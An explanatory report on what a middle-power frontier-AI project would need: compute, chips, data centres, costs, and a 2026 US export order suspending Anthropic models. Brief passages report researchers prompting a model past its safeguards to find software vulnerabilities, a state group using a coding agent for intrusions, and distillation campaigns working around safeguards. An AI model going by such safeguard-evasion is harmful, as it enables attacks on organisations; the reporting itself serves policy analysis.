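# Obstacles to a maximalist national frontier-AI project: compute, data centres, revenue and American chips

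## What a maximalist national AI project is and why countries consider one

A maximalist national AI project is an attempt by a country or group of countries outside the United States and China to train frontier AI models and run them at a large enough scale to gain strategic influence. Frontier models are the few general-purpose models that are the most capable in the world at a given time. Most governments already want something less ambitious. Chatham House, a London research institute, defines "sovereign AI" as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. Dozens of countries have published strategies for this, and a public data centre or a model trained on the national language can serve such a strategy.

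No one has yet tried a maximalist national AI project. The fullest sketch of one is *The Moonshot* (2026) by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes a coalition of middle powers, meaning countries other than the two AI leaders with enough wealth or industry to have a choice of AI strategies. The European Union, Canada and Australia would start, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join if their trust in Washington fell further. Leicht puts the cost at roughly 500 billion dollars over four years. He offers the essay both as a plan and as a reductio ad absurdum, and he expects governments to do none of it. An earlier proposal from Oxford, *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), was more hopeful. It argued that mid-sized economies could build competitive frontier models together if they pooled the computing capacity they already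 had or planned.

Such a project has two goals. The first is to train a model that matches the frontier. The second is to run that model widely enough, and replace it often enough, to matter strategically. A country could achieve the first without the second. Leicht writes that a frontier system alone "helps for about three months". American developers stay in front because they sell their models to a huge market and spend the proceeds on the next ones. A country that trained one excellent model but could not fund its successor would soon fall behind, even though it would still own the hardware. To matter strategically, it would need enough computing capacity to supply its own ministries, armed forces and companies if foreign supply stopped, and a way to finance the next model.

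### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple processing units whose connections each have a numerical strength, or weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that an algorithm sets the weights during training by adjusting them whenever the model makes a mistake. The finished weights and the network's design make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Some developers publish their weights, which makes their models "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can cut off a customer's access.

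Researchers begin by training many smaller models to find out which designs, data and training methods are worth scaling up, and much of this effort yields nothing useful. In the main training run, thousands of chips work for weeks or months while the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of it. The developer then trains the model further by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for solving problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests or do work.

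Every stage uses compute, the computing power that chips and data centres provide. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers once relied mainly on larger models and longer initial training, but improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training and from extra compute when the model is used. This is one reason to distrust the low cost figures quoted for some Chinese models. Leicht accepts that a final training run in 2025 may have cost only a few million dollars, but that figure leaves out the experiments, the further training and the compute a laboratory uses to run its own models as research assistants.

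In late 2026 the leading closed models are American. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, count Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok among the frontier systems. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to individuals and businesses generally. Even in this group, the weaker companies are in an uncomfortable position. Leicht points out that SpaceXAI now rents computing power to its rival Anthropic. Chinese developers follow with open-weight models. In July 2026 British and American government testers ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one of these models, through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, whose safeguards the testers had turned off.

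No middle power has a company at this level. Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto are the best-known companies to have tried, and Leicht judges that neither has come close. Hardware is just as concentrated. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, puts Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure below 5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China.

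### Where AI chips come from

AI chips are processors that carry out vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and no country makes the best ones alone. An American company, most often Nvidia, designs the chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures it by printing microscopic circuits onto silicon wafers. For the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, is placed next to the processor to supply data fast enough for it to work without delays. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

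Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that American industry also depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for optics, measuring equipment, wafers and specialised materials, while those countries depend on American processors, models and cloud services. Several steps in the supply chain are chokepoints, with so few suppliers that a refusal by one of them stops everything downstream. A middle-power project would have to buy its chips from an American designer under American export rules, but some of its likely members control steps that the designer cannot do without.

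### The directive of June 2026

Before June 2026, Europeans talked about an American "kill switch" for AI as a theoretical danger. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and went on general sale, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities.

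At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. This included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Mondaq (2026), Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

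The company complied but disputed the grounds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own later tests, several weaker models, including a Chinese open-weight one, could identify the same vulnerabilities. On 26 June Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and users around the world regained access to Fable on 1 July, after nineteen days without it. Mythos returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic kept negotiating with the government over its international partners.

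The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that writes and enforces export controls, uses these letters to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. BIS can issue them quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. BIS had already used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China.

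Commerce relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown finds no precedent for extending such grounds to every foreign person worldwide (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

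A more basic doubt is whether using Fable remotely counts as an export, since the user receives answers but never the weights. BIS held in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and a bill now before Congress would give the agency the power over remote access that it seems to have assumed it already had. Commerce might reply that a determined user can send a model enormous numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The Harvard essay disputes this by comparing it to reconstructing a program's source code from the compiled version. Engineers can do that with effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

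Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. But the weakness of the legal case offers little reassurance to a foreign government. The models became unavailable in one evening, and Commerce lifted the order a week after the lawsuit began.

### How allies reacted

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, the following week. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight, but he was also looking for a way to keep buying them. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks with the heads of the American companies about getting access to the most advanced models through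 "trusted partners".

The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on Mistral's technology (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*). The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Earlier in the year, Carney had proposed that middle powers share computing resources and use their companies' places in the supply chain as leverage.

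These leaders were asking for alternatives or better terms, and hardly any of their requests amounted to an attempt to build frontier AI. The same was true six months later. In December, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, presented joint AI projects by eight large European companies, while 80 other firms put forward projects worth a little over 3 billion euros, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

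### The argument for going all the way

The case for the maximalist version rests on three premises.

1. Frontier AI is decisive: whoever has the best systems gains an economic and military advantage that others cannot make up.
2. Access can be revoked: a country that relies on American models may lose them at any time, and neither alliance nor commercial interest reliably prevents it.
3. No substitute exists: neither a weaker model nor a negotiated guarantee of access would protect the country.

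If all three are true, a country without a frontier model of its own is at the mercy of those who have one.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from cybersecurity. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and that the agent had done an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski present the case as a warning to states that depend on foreign models, but they place the danger in the future because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. This evidence falls well short of showing that frontier models give a decisive advantage across the economy. Some critics reject that idea outright. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, for example, Caffarra (2026) mocks the view that frontier models are the core of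 all value.

The events of June 2026 confirmed half of the second premise, that the American government can cut off its allies within hours. It is less clear whether it would do so for long while Americans kept their access. Leicht himself thinks the motive was domestic cybersecurity and the harm to allies an afterthought. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI, he added that the shutdown did not strictly treat foreigners worse, because Americans had lost Fable too. But Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The order was aimed at foreigners, and American organisations regained Mythos first. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data, according to Mondaq, so a second order of this kind might fall on foreigners alone. DW reported that the government has also been cautious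 with OpenAI, asking it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj accepts Leicht's other assumptions for the sake of argument but still wants middle powers to pool their chokepoints and bargain for access before they stake everything on their own model. Brookings holds that no middle power can match the United States or China across the board, and recommends enough capacity and choice to keep dependence from becoming subordination. A country might also settle for a "fast follower", a developer that stays some months behind the frontier at lower cost. Leicht himself prefers access deals for now, but he argues that every such policy is a bet that one of the premises is false. If they were all true, he thinks the only safe option would be for a country to have its own frontier model.

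The argument also needs a fourth premise, that the project has a reasonable chance of success. He says that nobody contests the logic, only the premises, but the existing premises show only that a country needs a frontier model, not that it could build one. A coalition that spent its money and bargaining power on a failed attempt would be worse off than one that had imported its AI and used the money elsewhere. The chance of success depends on computing power, data centres and electricity, American chips, researchers, the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work, public money, and eventually revenue. The chips and, in the early years, the best agents would have to come from the United States, the country described as unreliable in the second premise.

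## How much computing power the project would need

A laboratory uses its compute for five things: initial training of the model it will release, further training of that model, experiments and failed runs, its own AI agents, and inference for customers. No company publishes the full breakdown, but company filings and outside estimates cover most of it. In all of them, the training run for the released model is a small part of the total.

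### How a leading laboratory divides its compute

The best recent figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic filed before it listed on the stock market in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent 8.95 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Of this, 2.38 billion, or about 27 per cent, went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most another 0.64 billion, which leaves at least 5.93 billion, about two-thirds, for training, research and internal use. The share for serving customers was low partly because Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand. OpenAI, which has around a billion users, divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*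 (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) separates final runs, which include both the initial and further training of a released model, from the rest of the research budget. OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research compute in 2024, 9.6 per cent of it on final runs. Two much smaller Chinese companies disclosed their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent 141 million dollars over a year, 22.6 per cent of it on final runs, and Z.ai had spent 216 million, 12.3 per cent of it on final runs. The rest of the money went on experiments at various sizes, artificially generated training data and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the actual operations than of spending, because chips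 stand idle more often during experiments than during a well-prepared final run.

The compute used by internal agents is the hardest item to isolate. Richard Waters, drawing on Anthropic's filings in a column on technology jobs, reports that earlier in 2026 the company's monthly internal use of AI, valued at customer prices, overtook its spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Customer prices exaggerate the compute involved, since Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use only 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run research agents, but 35 per cent for the experiments those agents carry out. If that is right, agents raise a laboratory's need for compute mainly by producing more ideas to test.

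Recent figures show how far the shift from initial to further training has gone. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the "pretraining loss" of successive Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, so lower is better. According to the Chinese news site ITHome (2026), Kaplan compared it with an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o1, which had much more training in reasoning, scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A project that spent its money on one enormous initial run and economised on everything after it could expect a model like GPT-4.5.

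### Working out a final run

The length of a run follows from four numbers:

time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers that can have fractional parts. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

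A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 13 days on 100,000 Blackwell-class chips, meaning chips comparable to Nvidia's generation of 2024 to 2026. Nvidia rates one of these, the B200, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster would perform 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and finish the run in 1.1 million seconds.

That comes to 31 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume 1.50 to 3 dollars an hour for an older Nvidia chip, but demand has pushed prices up since. According to the Japanese magazine Toyo Keizai (2026), SpaceXAI rents Anthropic computing capacity equal to about 325,000 chips for 1.25 billion dollars a month, or around 5.30 dollars per chip-hour. The run costs 93 million dollars at 3 dollars an hour and 163 million at SpaceXAI's price. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of further training,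 costs more per operation. Denain and Wu put its utilisation between 5 and 20 per cent. At 10 per cent utilisation throughout, the run would take 51 days and cost four times as much.

Most actual frontier runs are no larger than this. According to ITHome, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. backslashN (2026) adds in a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the count includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that a larger model in 2027 might take 1.5 × 10²⁷. The larger model would occupy 100,000 chips for more than six months, so a laboratory would want several hundred thousand of them working together. Training cost less a generation ago. In a note that Willison (2025)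 posted, Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Many governments could afford 160 million dollars, but that would pay for only the final training run. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would have paid for between 36 and 64 runs of that size, yet the company released only a handful of models. Most of the difference is the cost of finding out what to train. A project without that knowledge would have to buy it, hire people who have it, or repeat the experiments, and then do so again for the next model.

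### Leicht's three million chips

Leicht bases his estimate on the compute that one major American laboratory has already scheduled, rather than on the size of a training run. The project would need less than that for inference, because it would have few customers in its early years, and perhaps more for research. He also assumes that the American laboratories will add to their present plans. He therefore estimates that the project would need at least about 3 million Blackwell-class chips over four years, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts (GW). These would cost 275 to 300 billion dollars including the data centres, more than half the project's budget. He writes that he is no expert on chips and that his numbers "might be off by a lot", and he claims confidence only in the order of magnitude.

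Three million such chips could complete the run in the example in about ten hours. A fleet of that size makes sense only for a laboratory that runs many experiments, trains several models a year and keeps thousands of agents at work. Whether such a laboratory needs that many chips can be checked against the compute of existing ones, which Epoch AI estimates in H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that preceded Blackwell. A B200 has about 2.3 times its peak speed, so Leicht's fleet comes to roughly 6.8 million H100-equivalents.

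| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |
| Leicht's project, after four years | about 6.8 million | order of magnitude only |

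On these figures the project would eventually have more compute than all five laboratories had together at the end of 2025, but the leading laboratories are also expected to grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and an internal OpenAI forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. A project that began in 2027 would therefore take until about 2031 to reach the electrical capacity that forecasters expected each of these two laboratories to have before it started.

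The project could close part of that gap by having fewer customers. Suppose OpenAI reaches 12 GW at the end of 2027 and still gives half of it to research. The project would match that half about three years later if it used its whole fleet for research. Chips bought in those later years would also do more work per watt than Blackwell. Leicht's figure therefore looks about right for a laboratory that wants to work as the leaders do in 2026 and 2027, but it is too low for staying level with them into the 2030s unless their growth slows sharply.

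World chip production is large enough to supply the project. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and that the world's stock tripled during that year, which implies that about 13 million were added. The project's four-year order equals roughly half of that year's output, and output has grown since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. But the largest buyers reserve capacity years ahead. Tom's Hardware counts about $800 billion in compute contracts in Anthropic's filing, some of them running to 2036. A new customer would compete with orders like these even if Washington raised no objection.

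The project would also need people who could use the chips well. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) identifies only five companies that have been able to spend at the frontier, and argues that the spending is not bringing three of them success. Its main example is Meta, which has about a million H100-equivalents for frontier AI but, in the blog's judgement, has never produced a leading general-purpose model.

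### How fast the target moves

OpenAI's fleet grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute has also risen fourfold a year, from 433 million dollars in 2023 to nearly 10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). The largest single data centre has doubled in capacity every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Individual training runs have grown less steadily. Each numbered generation of GPT used to take about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 broke the pattern, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that Anthropic has also improved its models without much larger runs.

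AI companies cannot quadruple their chip fleets every year for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute annually while the world's stock triples. They would hold about 80 per cent within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as chip production. Keeping up the old pace would then require investment in AI to more than double each year from a level of perhaps a trillion dollars. Such a slowdown is a late starter's best hope of catching up on hardware, but it would come after the two leaders had taken most of the supply.

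Better methods, however, reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models and tests from different years on a single scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. According to ITHome, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that much of the recent gain in capability has come from better algorithms and not only from more compute, though he still regards compute as basic to research.

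These improvements help a country content with last year's capabilities a great deal. A project aiming for parity with the leaders gains much less, because the leaders apply the same improvements to their own, larger fleets of chips. It also has to learn the improvements, but leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, and rediscovering them takes experiments that use compute.

One can put a rough number on that handicap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of progress in methods is proportional to

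(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this formula, research labour includes the work of AI agents. A laboratory with the same labour as the leader but half the research compute would improve its methods at 73 per cent of the leader's speed, and one with a tenth of the compute at 35 per cent. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says his main conclusion does not depend on them. It is harder to dispute the formula's underlying reasoning that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work.

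AI progress may also be speeding up. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, an evaluation group given unusually deep access to Anthropic, found the capabilities of Anthropic's models advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Tadepalli puts that share below half after accounting for the accompanying growth in research compute. On either account, a new project would start at a disadvantage because it would have fewer chips and would have to buy its AI agents from rivals.

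### What the Chinese laboratories show

Chinese companies come within months of the frontier with far less hardware than Leicht estimates the project would need, and sceptics will cite them against the estimate. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI put the gap for open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Epoch average of seven months for Chinese models generally, and suggests adding two more because American companies often hold back finished models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

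The same article reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips the Chinese rent abroad. On the face of it, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute falls only three to nine months behind.

Following the AI frontier costs far less than leading it, but far more than the "few million dollars" that people quote for the final runs of models such as DeepSeek's R1. Denain and Wu's percentages imply that MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs over a year and Z.ai about $27 million. Their total spending on research compute was more than four times as high at MiniMax and eight times as high at Z.ai, whose figure omits the hardware it owns. OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was 35 times MiniMax's total and 23 times Z.ai's.

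Followers save money because the leaders have already done much of the work. IFP estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets followers recover about six and a half of those months. The evidence for the distillation estimate is thin and comes largely from DeepSeek's published experiments with R1.

ChinaTalk thinks distillation is only part of the benefit of following, and prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind someone else. A company a few months behind can buy practice problems and specialised data after the price has dropped, concentrate on techniques that others have shown to work, and listen to gossip. Chinese companies have made extensive use of distillation. Anthropic attributed roughly 13 million exchanges with Claude to a single campaign by MiniMax, and a later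 one by Alibaba involved 151 million.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find efficiency improvements faster than those with more, and ChinaTalk adds that Chinese inventions spread to American companies too. Denain and Wu used company accounts to look for signs that Chinese companies save compute by following others' work. A company that can skip experiments this way should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share is larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

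If following American developers explains most of the Chinese result, it shows how little compute a country needs to follow a leader, provided that there is one and that its models are open to use. Supporters of a maximalist project doubt that they can count on those conditions. American companies are already trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Coding ability will be hard to protect from distillation, because an agent's edits and test runs remain visible on the customer's machine even when the company hides the model's reasoning. A coalition that depended on American chips would also take a risk by copying American models against their owners' wishes.

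IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a shortage of compute would delay a project that cannot draft. Sixteen is four doublings, so if 16 times less compute means 13 months of delay, each halving adds a little over three months. A project with half the leader's compute would trail by about three months, and one with a quarter by six or seven, assuming equally good researchers and a steady relation between compute and time. By this estimate, cutting Leicht's fleet to 750,000 chips would put the project about half a year further behind, a delay some might accept. Leicht doesn't accept it because he thinks second place is worth too little, and the case for his larger fleet depends much more on that judgement than on any fact about training.

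### Whether a new paradigm could need less

Some researchers hope to avoid this contest by finding a different kind of AI. Leicht mentions AMI, the company that the French computer scientist Yann LeCun founded to build "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave instead of predicting text. He also mentions LawZero, the non-profit of the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. He calls such efforts long shots. The new method might not exist or might fail at the most important tasks, and a frontier developer with more compute and talent would probably find it first.

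The hope has some basis in recent history. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 came from a new way of training a model of much the same underlying quality, and extrapolating from the size of initial training runs would not have predicted it. But OpenAI made the jump with one of the largest computing fleets in the world, and reinforcement learning has since come to require a lot of compute too.

Small laboratories also have trouble recognising which of their ideas are good. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements to algorithms do little at small scale and a great deal at large scale. He gives an example, with invented numbers, of a design that saves a tenth of the training compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A team that could run only the smaller test might well discard it.

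Even a real discovery would help the project only while rivals could not copy it, or if extra compute added little to it. If a new method made training ten times cheaper for everyone, the company with the most chips would still be ahead. Somebody could conceivably find an approach that works very well on a modest cluster and hardly improves on a large one, but no frontier system so far has behaved like that. Leicht would include bets on new paradigms in a broad portfolio, but for the project itself he picks the only method known to reach the frontier, because it is the one he thinks he could defend to a sceptical finance ministry.

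## Building and powering the data centres

Leicht's three million chips would need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, and the electricity supply usually determines when chips can start running. Engineers measure a data centre's size by its IT power, which is the most its computing hardware can draw, or by its facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that facility power is about 1.2 times IT power at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere.

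Leicht's total of 5 to 6 GW for the whole facility looks a little low. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, uses Blackwell-generation chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing capacity of 1.02 million H100s on 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power. At that ratio, the project's fleet, equal to about 6.8 million H100s, would need 5.5 GW of IT power, or 6.6 to 7.7 GW with overheads. The 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. The project would have to build about a third as much in four years.

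### From an empty site to running chips

A developer first finds land and gets planning and environmental permits. It then secures power, either from the grid or from generators on the site (known as "behind the meter" power). It orders chillers and cooling towers to remove heat, and transformers to lower the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level the site can use. Builders put up the halls while the developer waits for this equipment. Technicians then install racks, cables and finally the chips, and the operator switches the site on in stages.

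*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), by three of Leicht's colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, has the fullest comparison of how long this takes. It models a 100 MW data centre in ten countries, and most of the durations below come from it. The fit-out time is a standard Epoch AI assumption, and the time for the building shell is the build time at fast American sites minus the fit-out time.

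| Step | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Land and planning permits | Rarely public, and very variable |
| Grid connection | About 3 years in Scotland, 5 or more in the rest of Britain |
| On-site gas power | 1 to 2 years in the United States |
| Large transformers | More than 2 years on average in North America, up to 5 |
| Large gas turbines | 2 to 3 years or more |
| Building shell | About 8 to 13 months at fast American sites |
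| Fit-out and chip installation | About 5 months after the roof is complete |
| First operation to full power | About 1 year for 100 MW |

Many of these steps overlap, so the total time is shorter than their sum. Power is normally the slowest step. Among the large American sites in Epoch AI's data, those that relied mainly on the grid took an average of 25 months from the start of the project to first operation, while those with their own generators took 13. The buildings and chips were similar, so most of the 12-month difference probably came from waiting for electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect future projects to take longer because queues have grown, at about 30 months for sites on the grid and 18 for those with their own generators.

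Permits can also take years, though some come within weeks. The Abilene site got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. The American company Colt took six years to go from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100 MW data centre there.

On-site gas has let American developers avoid the grid queue, but other countries have hardly begun to use it. According to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), developers in August 2026 planned about 180 GW of gas generation for data centres in the United States, 11 GW in Canada and 4 GW in the rest of the world. Many of these plants may never be built. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold its entire output through 2028. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that an AI data centre's demand swings quickly and widely, and that small on-site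 plants struggle to follow it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think on-site gas works well for hundreds of megawatts, but that most gigawatt sites will eventually need the grid.

Even the most experienced builders miss their dates. In November 2025, when no AI site had reached 1 GW of facility power (IT power plus overheads), Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the leading American sites would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to do so. The fastest was expected to be Colossus 2 in Memphis, which xAI, now SpaceXAI, planned to bring to 1 GW in twelve months, by February 2026. According to later Epoch AI data, its IT power was 490 MW in early April and 946 MW in mid-June, so it passed 1 GW of facility power two to four months late. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was due to reach 1 GW in May. In late November it had 676 MW of IT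 power, or about 0.8 GW with overheads.

Epoch AI's data include no operating site of this size outside the United States. The two largest, in Johor in Malaysia and at Huawei's Horinger campus in China, each had about 240 MW of IT power in the summer of 2026. In the countries Leicht would invite, the largest was Google's Waltham Cross site near London, at 88 MW. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,246 MW, about fourteen times as much as Waltham Cross. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

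### What a gigawatt costs

Leicht's 275 to 300 billion dollars for 5 to 6 GW works out at 46 to 60 billion per GW. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated 44 billion per GW of server power, with 30 billion for computing hardware and 14 billion for land, buildings, labour, and electrical and cooling equipment. The same data centre costs only about 30 billion per GW of facility power, because some of that power runs the cooling. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of nearly 40 billion is between Epoch AI's two totals per GW.

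Estimates for individual projects vary just as much. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI put the cost of Prometheus at 18 billion dollars when it drew about 691 MW, or 26 billion per GW. Quartz (2026) gives more than 400 billion for about 7 GW of planned Stargate sites, or about 57 billion per GW. A cost per gigawatt is hard to interpret without knowing which power figure it uses and whether it includes the chips.

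Leicht seems to expect the project to pay one and a half to two times the usual price per GW of facility power. The gap is much smaller if the cost is calculated from the number of chips he assumes. Three million chips need about 5.5 GW of IT power, which would cost 242 billion dollars at Epoch AI's 44 billion per GW. His estimate is 14 to 24 per cent higher than that.

According to Leicht, a newcomer would pay more because it would have to hire construction expertise at a premium and compete for scarce chips. Poor construction management can raise the total only so far, since hardware makes up 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost. Overspending by half on everything except hardware would add 7 billion dollars per GW, or 16 per cent, to the total. A 10 per cent surcharge on hardware would add another 3 billion, bringing the cost to 54 billion per GW of IT power, close to the top of Leicht's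 estimate for the fleet.

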